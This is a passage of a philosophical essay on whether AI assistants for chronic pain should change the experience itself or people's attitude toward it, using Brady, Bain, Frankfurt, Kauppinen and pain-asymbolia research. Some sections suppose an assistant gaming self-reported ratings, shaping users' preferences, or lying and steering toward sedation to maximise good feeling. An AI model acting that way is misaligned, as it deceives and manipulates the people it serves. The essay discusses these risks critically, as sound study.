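# Should Aligned AI Systems Change People's Attitudes Toward Their Experiences or the Experiences Themselves?

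## What it means to change an attitude toward an experience

Acceptance training teaches people to have an unpleasant experience without fighting it. Therapists offer it to people with chronic pain through mindfulness courses or acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a form of talking therapy. According to *A Confirmatory Factor Analysis of Facets of Psychological Flexibility*, an ACT therapist helps patients give up failed attempts to control or avoid pain, and pursue their goals and values while still in pain. Accepting pain in this sense does not mean liking it or approving of its cause. Researchers usually treat acceptance as one part of a wider skill called "psychological flexibility", which *Do Acceptance‐ and Mindfulness‐Based Interventions Improve Psychological Flexibility* describes as staying open to unwelcome thoughts and feelings while acting on one's values.

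The method raises the question of whether an AI system meant to improve people's lives should improve their experiences or leave those experiences unchanged and change how much people mind them.

A woman who has had back pain for years might ask an AI assistant for help. The assistant can help her treat the cause, for example by finding a physiotherapist and helping her keep up her exercises. It can help her dull the pain by discussing painkillers she could ask her doctor about. It can coach her in accepting the pain. Or it can first ask which of these she wants.

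Her request is an ordinary one by now. OpenAI has announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026). Some chatbots already coach acceptance. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Cheng, Abraham and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the therapy app Wysa for people with chronic pain. It encourages users to acknowledge the pain, stop "unproductive attempts to control pain", act as if pain did not imply disability, and work toward a satisfying life despite it. Solace, a newer chatbot that runs on large language models, draws on ACT among other therapies. *A Therapeutic Conversational Agent (Solace) for Management of Chronic Pain* (Slepian, Buryk-Iggers and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 175 people with chronic pain each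 talked to it for about half an hour.

### Intensity, unpleasantness and minding

Pain researchers often ask for two ratings of the same pain: intensity, which is how strong the sensation is (for example, how hot or sharp), and unpleasantness, which is how bad it feels. To explain the difference, they compare pain to a radio, since a listener can report how loud it is or how unpleasant it is to hear. Price and colleagues wrote the standard wording, which *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reproduces.

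In *Self-reported pain and disability outcomes from an endogenous model*, a study of muscular back pain, participants marked the intensity of the day's worst pain on a 100-millimetre line from "none" to "worst imaginable", and marked its unpleasantness on a separate 100-millimetre line. Researchers call unpleasantness divided by intensity the affective ratio. In clinical pain, this ratio is often one or more.

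The two ratings tend to rise and fall together, so much so in heat pain that *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* used a single "painfulness" score for both. Better evidence that they track different things comes from the clinic. In 1928 the psychiatrists Erwin Stengel and Paul Schilder discovered pain asymbolia, a very rare condition that follows strokes and brain tumours. They and their successors pinched their patients, pricked them with pins and gave them electric shocks. The patients said they felt pain. But they did not wince or pull away, and they said the pain was "nothing". The philosopher David Bain concludes, in *When Pain Isn’t Painful*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, that these people feel pain with no unpleasantness in it. (This puts Bain at odds with the International Association for the Study of Pain, whose definition, as the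 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* quotes it, makes every pain unpleasant.)

Bain treats prefrontal lobotomy, once a last resort for chronic pain, as a different case. After the operation, some patients said that the old pain was still there but no longer bothered them, yet they reacted normally to pinpricks. Bain suggests that their pain stayed unpleasant and that the surgery removed their further distress about it, such as anxiety over its cause or over whether it would become unbearable.

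If that is right, a helper could work on something besides an experience's intensity and unpleasantness. The evidence comes from people with brain damage, and it is far from showing that a chatbot or an eight-week course can do anything similar. But it does suggest that the distinction between an experience and a person's attitude toward it is more than verbal.

Michael Brady, a philosopher at Glasgow, has given the distinction its most exact form. Brady's slogan, from *Precis of Suffering and Virtue* (2021), is that "suffering is unpleasantness that we mind". The full definition has two layers:

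- An unpleasant experience is a sensation plus a desire that the sensation stop.
- Suffering is an unpleasant experience plus an *occurrent* desire that the unpleasant experience stop.

Minding is the desire in the second line. The definition seems to mention the same desire twice, but *Suffering as Experiential* (Brady, 2022) distinguishes the two. Philosophers infer the first desire, which makes a sensation unpleasant, to explain why unpleasant sensations move people to act. The person doesn't notice this desire and just feels something nasty. Minding is directed at the whole nasty experience, and it has to be occurrent, which means active in the person's mind at the time. An occurrent desire pushes someone to act, pulls their attention, or figures in their deliberations. Someone absorbed in a film may have a mildly sore knee and would, if asked, prefer the soreness gone. While that preference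 is idle, the soreness is unpleasant but the person is not suffering.

Brady's account has critics, and the case for changing attitudes depends partly on how well it can be defended against them. Even if the account turns out to be wrong or incomplete, it is useful for classifying each kind of help for the woman with back pain.

Treating the cause of her pain changes the sensation. If her back heals, she has nothing left to find unpleasant or to mind. Painkillers are harder to classify, since a drug may reduce the sensation or may remove its unpleasantness. Daniel Dennett pointed out long ago that some people on morphine say they still feel pain but do not mind it. Adam Shriver, who writes on pain science and ethics, leaves open what has changed for them. Their sensation may be different, or they may have stopped disliking it. They may also still dislike it but not want to avoid it, or only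 pay less attention to it.

Acceptance coaching tries to change how much a person minds an experience. In a review of Brady's *Suffering and Virtue*, Erica Stonestreet points out that one could relieve suffering by stopping the sensation or by stopping the desire that makes it unpleasant. The definition also allows a third way, which is to quiet the desire that the unpleasant experience stop. Because only an occurrent desire counts, the woman need not become indifferent to her pain. She can still prefer a life without it, as long as that preference no longer dominates her day. This is close to what ACT therapists say they aim for.

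Accepting pain, as researchers measure it, does not always mean minding it less. One part of the standard pain acceptance questionnaire, which Slepian and colleagues gave to Solace's users, measures how far people get on with their lives regardless of pain, and the other measures how willing they are to have it. Someone who forces herself to go to work every morning and hates every minute could score well on the first part while minding her pain as much as ever.

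Ratings of unpleasantness are similarly ambiguous. The radio instructions define unpleasantness as how "disturbing" or "bothersome" the pain is, but those words could equally describe how much a person minds it. So when unpleasantness ratings fall after acceptance training, the pain may feel less bad, or it may feel just as bad but bother people less.

The remaining option is to ask the woman what she wants, which changes neither her pain nor how much she minds it.

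### Minding an experience and endorsing a desire

Brady calls minding a second-order attitude because its object already contains the first-order desire that a sensation stop. The label is unfortunate, because philosophers had been using "second-order" for something else since Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971).

Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire. When people also want that first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act, they have a second-order volition. In an example retold in course notes from Pomona College, a doctor who treats addicts might wish to feel their craving in order to understand it, without any wish to take the drug. The doctor would then have a second-order desire but not a second-order volition.

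Frankfurt's best-known examples are three drug addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wants not to want it. The willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered whether to approve of the craving. They differ in endorsement, which is a person's approval, on reflection, of having a given desire or attitude. Frankfurt later extended the idea from desires to feelings. We can "approve of what we notice ourselves feeling" (Frankfurt, 2005) or disapprove of it, and we can want to be different from what we find ourselves to be.

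Minding and endorsing are different, though easy to confuse because both are attitudes that people take to their own mental states. Young children illustrate the difference. Brady thinks that a one-year-old can mind an unpleasant noise, because minding requires only an active desire for the unpleasant experience to end. Frankfurt counts young children among the wantons, who have no view about which desires should move them. If both are right, a baby crying at the noise of a lawnmower has a second-order attitude in Brady's sense but not in Frankfurt's.

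An adult can mind a feeling and also endorse minding it. A man whose wife has just died, for example, minds his grief because it is dreadful and he wants it to end. But if someone offered him a pill that would leave the sadness in place and stop him minding it, he might well refuse. Brady argues that grief over a loved one's death is fitting only if people mind it a good deal. A widower who agreed would see the pill as a way of caring less about his wife.

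The woman with back pain may be quite unlike him. Perhaps she is sick of minding the pain and would welcome anything that helped her mind it less. But she may also resemble him more than one would guess. She may believe that only her anger about the pain keeps her pressing her doctors for a diagnosis, and want to keep the anger for that reason. The assistant needs to know which attitude she endorses, and it can't infer that from the fact that she minds the pain. Even her endorsement doesn't settle the question. Frankfurt holds that people have freedom of the will when their wills fit their second-order volitions. Pomona College's notes include the question of whether it matters how that fit came about, if it came from causes outside a person's control such as upbringing. An assistant that coaches attitudes could be one of those causes.

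### Targets and measures

Suppose the assistant's developers want to train it on results. They need a target, which is the quantity they train or instruct the system to improve, and a measure to track it. The obvious measure is her own report. Once a week she rates her pain from 0 to 10, and a lower number counts as success.

Health researchers have known for decades that this sort of measure can change when the thing it measures doesn't. They call this response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. A patient rates chronic back pain at 5, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. Then the patient has renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone, and learns what very bad pain is like. Afterwards the patient rates the same back pain at 3. The patient has recalibrated the scale, but the back and how it feels are unchanged.

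Vanier and colleagues define response shift as observed change that target change does not fully explain. In their notation it occurs when

ψ₁(observed change | target change) ≠ ψ₂(observed change | target change, other variables),

where each ψ is a probability distribution. In words: if one already knew how much the target had changed, and learning something further (that the patient had adapted to an illness, for instance) still altered one's expectations about the score, then the score is picking up more than the target.

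Researchers use the term "response shift" differently. *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes*, a review of research on cancer patients, uses it for cases where patients report better outcomes because they have adapted psychologically, not because they are doing better. Vanier and colleagues use it only when adaptation changes how people answer the questions. Adaptation can also change the thing being measured, and then they consider the better score accurate.

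The target determines which of these acceptance coaching amounts to. Suppose that after a month with the assistant, the woman's rating has dropped from 5 to 3, and she minds her pain less although it feels the same. The lower score reflects a real improvement if the target is suffering in Brady's sense, but it is misleading if the target is how bad her back feels. Her rating would also be 3 if the exercises had worked, if she had had a kidney stone, or if she had noticed that the assistant seems pleased by low numbers. A system that receives only the ratings gets the same reward in all of these cases.

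More data would help somewhat. Developers could ask for intensity and unpleasantness separately, though the two ratings correlate and the wording can blur the distinction. They could also use the "then-test", which the education researcher Howard and colleagues devised in 1979 after a programme to reduce dogmatism seemed to have increased it. Participants rated themselves before and after the programme, then rated their earlier selves again by their new standards. If the woman now gives last month's pain a 3 as well, probably little has changed except her scale. But memory is unreliable, and people who expect to have improved tend to remember the past as worse than it was. The then-test would also do little to distinguish feeling less pain from minding it less. Nor would tracking her activity, because people do more when they are in less pain and also when they have learned to get on with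 life in pain. It is hard to think of an outside check that would settle the matter, because in self-reports, as Vanier and colleagues note, the respondent is "his/her own standard".

The gap between target and measure already exists in working products. Cheng and colleagues plan to test notifications that prompt people to use Wysa, assigning them by Thompson sampling, a method that increasingly favours whatever has worked best so far. In the short run, success is measured by engagement with the app. The main clinical outcome is a questionnaire score for depression and anxiety. Both are sensible things for a trial to record, but neither directly measures how anyone's back feels. In principle, a system that optimises such a measure may also have an incentive to change the preferences by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses this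 problem formally.

Better measurement would not tell the developers which target to choose. Three views compete here:

- On the **experience view**, the system should improve what people undergo, which for the woman means a back that hurts less.
- On the **attitude view**, the system should reduce how much people mind what they undergo, even if her back hurts as much as before.
- On the **self-determination view**, the system should change people's attitudes only as they themselves direct, so it coaches her in acceptance if that is the help she asks for.

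## The case for improving the experience itself

On the experience view, an assistant should try to make the woman's back hurt less, because coaching her to mind the pain less would leave her with the same pain. Three arguments support this view. They start from conflicting philosophical accounts of what pain and suffering are, which matters when deciding exactly what the system should aim at.

### Pain is bad because of how it feels

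The simplest argument goes like this:

1. An unpleasant pain is bad for the person who has it because of how it feels.
2. People mind pain because it feels bad. It does not feel bad because they mind it.
3. So if someone stops minding a pain that still feels the same, what was bad for her is still there.

In *Why Take Painkillers?*, Bain (2017) defends the first premise. Bain identifies three bad things about having an aching, rotten tooth: the damage to the tooth, the unpleasantness of the ache, and the anxiety or anger that follows. Some philosophers think the ache is bad only because of its effects. Manolo Martínez, for example, holds that pain is bad because it intrudes on people's plans and lowers the priority of their other goals.

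Bain replies with a story about Stan, an old and contented man who is minutes from a painless death and is walking barefoot on a beach to watch the sun set. In one version he steps on a sharp stone and feels a brief, intense pain. It does no damage and doesn't upset him, but it distracts him and he misses the last moment of the sunset. In the other version he doesn't step on the stone, but a rustle in the bushes distracts him just as much. Bain thinks the version with the pain is slightly worse for Stan, and that only the feel of the pain can explain why.

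This argument works better against Martínez than against the attitude view. Bain stipulates that the pain doesn't annoy Stan or make him anxious. But Stan might still have wanted it to stop during the second it lasted, which is enough for him to have minded it.

For the second premise, the best source is Massin (2019), in *Suffering Pains*. Olivier Massin separates pain from suffering completely. Pain is an episode in some part of the body, such as a toe. Suffering is an emotion, which has an object but no location. The two are related as danger is to fear, and Massin spells out the relation in three claims:

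- Suffering is the correct emotional reaction to pain.
- It arises in reaction to the felt badness of the pain.
- It is correct because pain is bad.

Massin points out that someone who steps on a small stone suffers from a pain that is already there. She doesn't turn a neutral feeling of pressure into a pain by suffering from it. And if pain were bad only because people suffered from it, nobody could give its badness as their reason for suffering.

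Massin's account supports the argument from how pain feels. It gives less support to the experience view as a whole, because Massin does not think a "correct" emotional reaction to pain is required, and having no emotional reaction is also permissible. On this account, a woman who learned to stop suffering from her back pain would be making no mistake, though she would be if she came to enjoy it. Massin also thinks suffering is itself unpleasant, so ending it removes something bad even if the pain remains.

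The third step faces a more direct challenge from people who still feel pain or discomfort but do not seem to be harmed by it. Bramble's examples in *Passé Pains* include patients with pain asymbolia, monks who have meditated for years, frequent flyers who no longer care about turbulence, and people who love saunas and very hot chillies.

Bradford (2020), in *The badness of pain*, offers a theory that fits such cases. According to this theory, called reverse conditionalism, pain is bad because of how it feels, but certain attitudes can cancel the badness. In a passage that Bramble quotes, Bradford mentions hands that ache from typing and doubts that life would be any better, in itself, without the ache. This is awkward for the experience view because, although Bradford agrees that the feel of a pain explains why it is bad, the theory implies that acceptance coaching could remove the badness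 without changing how the pain feels.

Bramble has several objections to Bradford. If a pain is bad until the person stops minding it, then someone who stops minding it is responding wrongly to something bad, and it would be odd if a wrong response could remove the badness. It is also unclear why the attitude and the pain must occur at the same time. If a change of attitude can remove a pain's badness, why can't someone remove the badness of last year's toothache by ceasing to mind it today?

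Bramble's own explanation is that the unbothered people have noticed that a pain exactly like earlier ones adds nothing new to a person's life, and so no longer harms them in itself. Strictly, the harm is having had that kind of pain at some point in life. This keeps the link between how bad a pain is and how it feels, but it has a serious drawback. It implies that ten years of the same backache are no worse in themselves than one year, leaving aside the despair they cause and the things they prevent. Bramble suspects that apparent counterexamples involve pains that have deepened or changed. Perhaps some do, but this would be hard to say to the woman with back pain.

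Bradford's theory is more modest but still weakens the argument. How pain feels gives a helper a strong reason to improve the sensation, but that doesn't mean changing the attitude achieves nothing.

### Suffering is about something

A mother who has lost her child suffers, so on Brady's definition she must want her grief to stop. In *The World According to Suffering*, Kauppinen (2019) doubts that she must. She may think grief is the right response, and she wants her child back. Brady could reply that she wants the grief to end but also has a higher-level desire for it to continue. Kauppinen thinks only someone defending a theory would insist that she wants it to end.

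Kauppinen instead proposes that to suffer is to see one's whole situation in a negative light. The situation seems to call for change, and the person wants that change but takes it to be out of her power, at least for now. This outlook must also be pervasive. It may colour everything, as in depression, or draw all of a person's thoughts to one thing, as in grief. Kauppinen quotes the philosopher Havi Carel on living with chronic breathlessness. She no longer sees a bicycle as an invitation to spend an afternoon outdoors, but as "a relic of days bygone".

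On this account, bodily pain leads to suffering when it changes how the rest of life looks. Kauppinen once had an infected wisdom tooth and could not sit, stand, listen to music or put up with ordinary requests from the children. An equally strong pain without this effect would not amount to suffering.

The argument for the experience view adds two premises to this account. The first is that calming a person down doesn't change her situation. The second is that a good helper cares about the things people suffer *from*, at least when those people see them accurately. For example, a lonely man wants company, and a chatbot that taught him to find his loneliness bearable would leave him as alone as before.

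Kauppinen's account doesn't establish the second of these premises. Kauppinen lists several ways to relieve suffering, including changing the situation, changing what people believe about it, widening their attention to take in good things, and changing what they care about, as the Stoics recommended. Each of these would really end the suffering. Preferring to change the situation requires a further view about what people owe each other, which is convincing in the lonely man's case but less decisive for the woman with back pain. Kauppinen counts pain as part of a person's situation, something she has to deal with like bad weather, so a painkiller would change the woman's situation even if it did nothing for her spine.

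### Pain as information

In *The Sources of Normativity*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard describes pain as "the perception of a reason", not the reason itself. A hungry animal has a reason to eat, which is that it will die if it doesn't. The animal doesn't know this, but in feeling hunger and revolting against it, the animal perceives that its condition needs to change. Korsgaard treats pity the same way, as a perception that another person's condition needs to change. People who pity someone don't usually take a tranquilizer to deal with the feeling, because that wouldn't change the other person's condition.

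Pain alerts people that something is wrong and motivates them to fix it. Acceptance weakens that motivation, so if the problem remains, they are less likely to fix it. A helper should therefore make sure the problem gets fixed and leave the motivation alone. This argument has some practical support. Bain notes that people who cannot feel pain die young, and Kauppinen notes that a toothache sends people to the dentist to have the tooth fixed, when a painkiller would be enough if they only wanted relief.

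But Korsgaard rejects the starting point of the argument from how pain feels. She thinks pain is painful partly because people are inclined to fight the sensation. She says nausea, migraine and pinpricks have no feeling in common, so something else must make them all pains. She adds that lying down helps with pain even though the sensations stay the same, though this may be a poor example, since lying down can change the sensation of back pain a good deal. She agrees with the Stoics and Buddhists that people could end pain if they stopped fighting it, but thinks they are wrong to conclude that people should, because some pains are worth having.

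Massin denies that suffering is a way of perceiving how bad a pain is. If it were, he argues, people who wanted relief would be refusing to face the facts, and it would be hard to say what a torturer does wrong, since making victims suffer would only make them aware of how bad their pain is. This doesn't refute Korsgaard, whose claim is about pain rather than suffering, but it is a reminder that being in pain is worse than receiving bad news.

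A bigger problem with using this argument to defend the experience view is that painkillers also interfere with the alarm. They may interfere more than acceptance does, because a woman who has accepted her pain can still notice if it moves or sharpens, whereas on strong painkillers she might not. If the information is what matters, the assistant should treat the cause of her pain and be at least as wary of dulling the pain as of changing her attitude to it.

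### Incurable pain and a harmless noise

Suppose the woman's doctors cannot repair her back and no drug makes it hurt less. If the assistant may only improve the sensation, it can do nothing more for her.

A defender of the experience view can answer that distress is an experience too. Distress is the last of the three bad things Bain finds in the case of the rotten tooth. Kauppinen says that suffering "redoubles the unpleasantness of the pain", because both the pain and the outlook it brings are unpleasant. Coaching that improved her outlook would therefore improve her experience, even if the sensation stayed the same. The pain is also of little further use once she and her doctors have learned all they can from it. Bain describes an even clearer case, in which a fault in the nervous system causes terrible pain in a healthy foot. That pain is no less bad even though the information it gives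 about the foot is false.

This answer is reasonable, but it is a large concession. The defender now accepts that encouraging acceptance is a legitimate way to help, and disagrees with the attitude view mainly about when to do it. The woman should first be offered treatment that would improve her back, if any exists.

Harmless sensations raise a different difficulty. A man might have a faint ringing in his ears, quieter than his fridge, and doctors who have found nothing wrong. But he is convinced that it means a brain tumour, and he lies awake listening to it. Massin uses tinnitus to illustrate the difference between a sensation and a reaction to it: people can express their annoyance at the ringing but cannot express the ringing itself. He also imagines Julie, who hallucinates a tarantula above her. Her fear is real although she is in no danger, and much the same is true of the man with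 tinnitus.

All three arguments assume that a person's attitude responds to something bad, either in the sensation or in her situation. But the ringing barely bothers this man as a sound, and nothing in his situation needs repair. His dread is what needs to change, and the obvious way to start is to tell him the truth. Fear can outlast the belief behind it, though, as in Bain's example of a man in a virtual-reality headset who knows he isn't on a cliff edge and may still be frightened. If telling the man with the ringing the truth doesn't end his dread, some form of coaching looks like the right treatment.

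Dread is an experience, as a defender of the experience view can again point out. But most attitudes that trouble people come with feelings, and if all these feelings count as experiences, the defender will have to approve of nearly everything that a defender of the attitude view would. To keep the two positions distinct, the defender has to give priority to improving the sensation or the situation when something is wrong with it, and turn to feelings about it when nothing is wrong or nothing else can be done.

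### Drugs, illusions and the experience machine

The main objection to the experience view is that a powerful system pursuing it could go badly wrong, even if its developers could measure exactly how good or bad a person feels. A system that maximises this quantity could steer the woman towards heavy sedation, which would end her pain but also take away most of her life. It could tell the grieving mother that her child had been found alive. The lie would relieve her grief for as long as she believed it because, on Kauppinen's account, suffering depends on how a situation seems to the sufferer.

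Robert Nozick considered an extreme case of this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and it would seem to them that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people had good reasons to refuse to plug in for life. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is hardly any kind of person. They also want contact with a reality not made by other people.

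If Nozick is right, things other than experience matter to how well a life goes, and a system that aimed only to improve experience would ignore them. But experience may still be important. The woman could refuse the machine and accept a painkiller without contradicting herself, since the painkiller wouldn't give her false beliefs about her life. Someone in permanent agony might even have good reason to plug in. The objection is much stronger for experiences that are about something, such as grief, loneliness or pride, than for a sore back.

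One response is to aim at the causes of bad experiences. Bain gives an example that shows how this differs from changing your attitude, although he uses it to criticise theories that explain the badness of pain through desire. In the example, your mother is ill and you want her to be well. One theory holds that her illness is what is bad for you, while another holds that it is the combination of her illness and your desire that she be well. The second theory implies that you could put things right either by helping her recover or by taking a pill that stops you wanting her to. Bain objects to this because your reason for trying to make her better is that she is ill. The same objection applies to a pill that left your desire in place and made you feel as if she had recovered.

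In cases like this, defenders of the experience view surely want the system to work on the cause. The argument that suffering is about something supports this, as does Korsgaard's claim about pain. Bodily pain is different. As Bain says, people take painkillers to reduce unpleasant pain, not to prevent damage, and that is a good reason to take them. A surgeon who repaired the woman's spine but left her in agony would not have done enough. Defenders should want the system to address both the damage to her spine and the way it feels.

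If a system aimed to fix the causes of people's bad experiences, drugs and lies would do less to achieve its goal. But its developers would have to specify what counts as a problem with a person's life rather than with how it feels. That may be easy for a slipped disc, but for a dull marriage or a job with no prospects, the system would need its own standard for what the person ought to be unhappy with, and she might not share it.

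## The case for changing the attitude

The woman with back pain minds it, and nobody has to work out what she ought to be unhappy about in order to see that. On the attitude view, her minding the pain is what an assistant should work on. The argument goes like this:

1. People suffer only when they mind an unpleasant experience.
2. They can come to mind it less while the sensation stays the same.
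3. What matters is that people suffer less.
4. In many cases nobody can change the sensation or its cause, or only at high cost.
5. So a system that is meant to make people suffer less should often work on how much they mind.

Trials of acceptance training can test the second premise, but the others depend more on philosophical argument. The first is the most distinctive, because anyone who thinks an unpleasant pain is already suffering will want to reduce the unpleasantness.

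### The second arrow

In the *Sallatha Sutta*, an early Buddhist discourse, the Buddha tells his monks that a trained disciple and an ordinary person both feel pain but respond to it differently. When something hurts, the ordinary person grieves, laments and beats his breast. He feels both a bodily pain and a mental one, like a man shot with one arrow and then a second. The disciple feels only the bodily pain. The Buddha adds that ordinary people resist pain and then chase pleasure, because they know no other escape from pain.

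The disciple still feels the first arrow as a painful feeling like anyone else's, which is what the second premise requires. But the second arrow is not quite minding in Brady's sense, since it is another painful feeling and Brady's minding is a desire. A defender of the experience view could therefore cite the *Sallatha Sutta* as support, because someone who avoids the second arrow has one bad experience instead of two. The training also detaches the disciple from pleasant feelings as well as painful ones, which is more than most patients want.

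Epictetus, a Stoic who had been a slave, teaches in the *Handbook* that people are upset by their judgments about things, not by the things themselves. Death is not terrible, he says, or Socrates would have found it so, and lameness hinders the leg but not the will. He reasons that distress involves judging that something bad has happened, but only a person's own choices can be good or bad for her, because nothing else is up to her. So if she is distressed about anything else, she has made a mistake that she can correct.

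If Epictetus is right, an assistant that taught people to stop minding pain would be teaching them the truth. His diagnosis fits the man who thought the ringing in his ears was a brain tumour, because his trouble is a false judgment. But the middle step of his argument also implies that years of back pain are not bad for the woman who has them, and that a child's death is not bad for the parents. Epictetus accepted this, and advised parents kissing a child to remind themselves that the child is mortal. Few developers would want to build this view into a product, but without it they lose his reason for thinking that people are wrong to mind pain.

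### Unpleasant experiences that people don't mind

Brady claims only that people don't mind some unpleasant experiences, such as a sore knee when they're absorbed in a film. Brady doesn't think that people who do mind pain are making a mistake. Several more examples come from critics, whom Brady answers in *Response to Commentators on Suffering and Virtue* (Brady, 2021).

Christian Miller imagines a tiny itch on his leg that he barely notices and quickly scratches. Since he acted to end the itch, it seems Brady must say that he was suffering, which is absurd. Brady replies that the desire for the itching sensation to stop is enough to explain the scratch. That desire makes the itch unpleasant, but Miller need not also have wanted the unpleasant experience to stop. So unpleasantness can move people to act even when they are not suffering.

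Remorse is a more serious case. Suppose someone has done something terrible and feels mildly bad about it. Brady thinks this response is inadequate because it lacks minding. A criminal who said his guilt was unpleasant but didn't really bother him would not seem very repentant.

Neither example settles the matter, because a mild itch and mild remorse are also less unpleasant than severe ones, so suffering may simply be unpleasantness above a certain level. To rule this out, Brady needs a case in which an experience stays very unpleasant but the person stops minding it. Masochists might provide one. Amy Coplan and Heather Battaly raise them as an objection, since masochists seem to want unpleasant pain. Brady answers that masochists want the sensation to stop, and that this desire makes it unpleasant, but that they don't want the whole painful experience to stop. That may be right, but they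 may instead not find the pain unpleasant at all, or they may mind it and want something else more.

### Patients whom pain does not bother

Patients with pain asymbolia look like a better test. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) goes through the case reports in detail. In 1988 the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients. The researchers squeezed the patients' calves and Achilles tendons, bent their joints too far, pricked and pinched them, and threatened them with punches and needles to the eyes. None of the patients groaned or got angry, and some laughed.

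Berthier's team also gave three of the six patients electric shocks of increasing strength. On average, these patients first called a shock painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five control subjects. The gap between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was over 600 per cent greater than in the controls. So the patients could tell roughly when a shock would hurt other people, but they tolerated much stronger shocks. Their heart rates rose and they sweated, as happens in other people.

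Nikola Grahek, whose book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* brought pain asymbolia to philosophers' attention, thought that ordinary pain has several components and that these patients' pain has lost the one that makes it unpleasant and moves people to act. Colin Klein thinks the change is in the patients rather than their pain. He writes that they "no longer care about the physical integrity of their bodies" (quoted in Klein and Duval, 2023, *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*). *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) borrows a comparison with a burglar alarm. On Grahek's theory, the system detects an intruder but the alarm doesn't sound, whereas on Klein's the alarm sounds but nobody responds.

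If Grahek is right, asymbolia is not evidence for or against the first premise, because the patients have no unpleasant experience that they could mind. Klein's theory is more promising, because if the pain is as unpleasant as ever and the patients are not suffering, unpleasantness is not enough for suffering.

Klein has some good evidence, because the patients ignored much more than pain. They didn't react when investigators came at them with hammers and knives, and a lorry nearly ran over one man who had recognised the sound of its horn. Not caring about their bodies can explain this behaviour, which a missing component of pain can't. Bain accepts this but still thinks Klein is wrong that the pain is unpleasant, because patients deny that it is and don't wince.

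Bain's own theory combines the two. Pain is unpleasant when it presents damage to the body as bad, and damage can seem bad only to someone who cares about their body. Similarly, someone who sees a rock falling towards a vase will be afraid for the vase only if they care about it. On this view, the patients' pain has stopped being unpleasant because they have stopped caring about their bodies.

This explains more of the behaviour than either rival, and it removes the support asymbolia seemed to give the first premise. Klein's theory may not support that premise much either. As Griffith and Kind describe it, pain is a command from the body, such as to keep weight off an ankle, and its unpleasantness is part of the person's reaction to that command. In that case, the patients again have pain that isn't unpleasant.

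Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients are in pain at all. Two patients in a 1948 report repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Another said that a prick hurt but that she didn't know what it was, and wondered whether it was her heart. Many of the patients also had trouble understanding language, which makes their answers hard to interpret. In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) reply that some patients had no such trouble and still described their experiences as pain. People whose pain had changed so much might well struggle to describe it, and doctors may have misdiagnosed the few who never reported pain.

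That is a fair reply, but there is little evidence either way. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. All six of Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, but the damage often extended to neighbouring areas. According to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, no one had replicated the finding when that paper appeared.

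Lobotomy fits Brady's account better than asymbolia does. Brady thinks the desire in an unpleasant sensation can move people even if they don't mind the sensation, as with an itch. So people who don't mind an unpleasant pain should still flinch from it. Asymbolics don't flinch, but the lobotomy patients who said their pain no longer bothered them did. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, reports that these patients' automatic reactions to harmful stimuli were often exaggerated. This is roughly what we would expect if their pain was still unpleasant but they no longer minded it. But they may only have been less anxious, as Bain suggests, and they were relaxed about many other things too.

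Duval and Klein mention milder cases. One is Dennett's example of morphine, although they admit that the reports come from people who are "very, very high on morphine". People with depersonalisation, a feeling of detachment from oneself, sometimes feel detached from their pain as well. Gerrans quotes one who said of a pain that "it feels as if it were somebody else's". By some estimates, up to 70 per cent of people have at least one episode of depersonalisation. These reports make it plausible that people can have pain without being troubled by it, but they don't establish that the pain was still unpleasant.

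### What indifference costs

Some people with pain asymbolia put their fingers in flames, and one woman pricked herself and jammed objects into her eyelids. Berthier's patients sometimes injured themselves seriously outside the laboratory and seemed unable to learn what to avoid.

People who stop minding pain won't necessarily end up like this. People who have never been able to feel pain are also prone to injury, but Bain points out that they try to avoid damage, and that asymbolics seem even worse at learning how. If Klein and Bain are right, asymbolics lack concern for their own bodies. Acceptance training doesn't aim to remove that concern. The woman with back pain can stop fighting the pain because she wants to get back to her garden, and still take care when she lifts a heavy pot.

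But the cases suggest that reducing how much people mind pain can go too far. If Klein is right, the most complete indifference to pain on record comes from indifference to the body. A system that rewarded every further reduction could push a person past the point where she still looks after herself, so it would need to check separately whether she notices new symptoms and acts on them.

### Babies, animals and suffering that nobody feels

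Jennifer Corns, another philosopher at Glasgow, objects that Brady's definition requires too much of small children. Corns doubts that a one-year-old can desire not to have a desire about the sound of a lawnmower. Brady replies that no one needs to have such thoughts, and that the child only has to want the nasty experience to stop.

This answers the worry about complicated thoughts, but not the whole objection. A baby who cries at a lawnmower presumably wants the noise to stop. Brady's theory requires her to want her *experience* of the noise to stop, and it isn't obvious that she distinguishes the two. The same goes for a dog with a broken leg. Bain's theory avoids this difficulty because an animal in pain only has to care about its body and doesn't need any attitude towards its own experiences. If babies and dogs can suffer without such attitudes, the first premise is false as it stands,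 and a helper who looked only for minding might overlook them. In practice the attitude view has little to offer them anyway, since nobody can teach them acceptance and they need someone to treat the leg or turn off the lawnmower.

Corns's own theory is a bigger threat to the case for changing the attitude. She holds that suffering is a significant disruption of a person's agency, roughly her ability to do things. In *Pain and Suffering*, Corns (2024) adds that suffering need not feel unpleasant and that people need not be aware of it. If she is right, someone could stop minding everything and still suffer as much as before.

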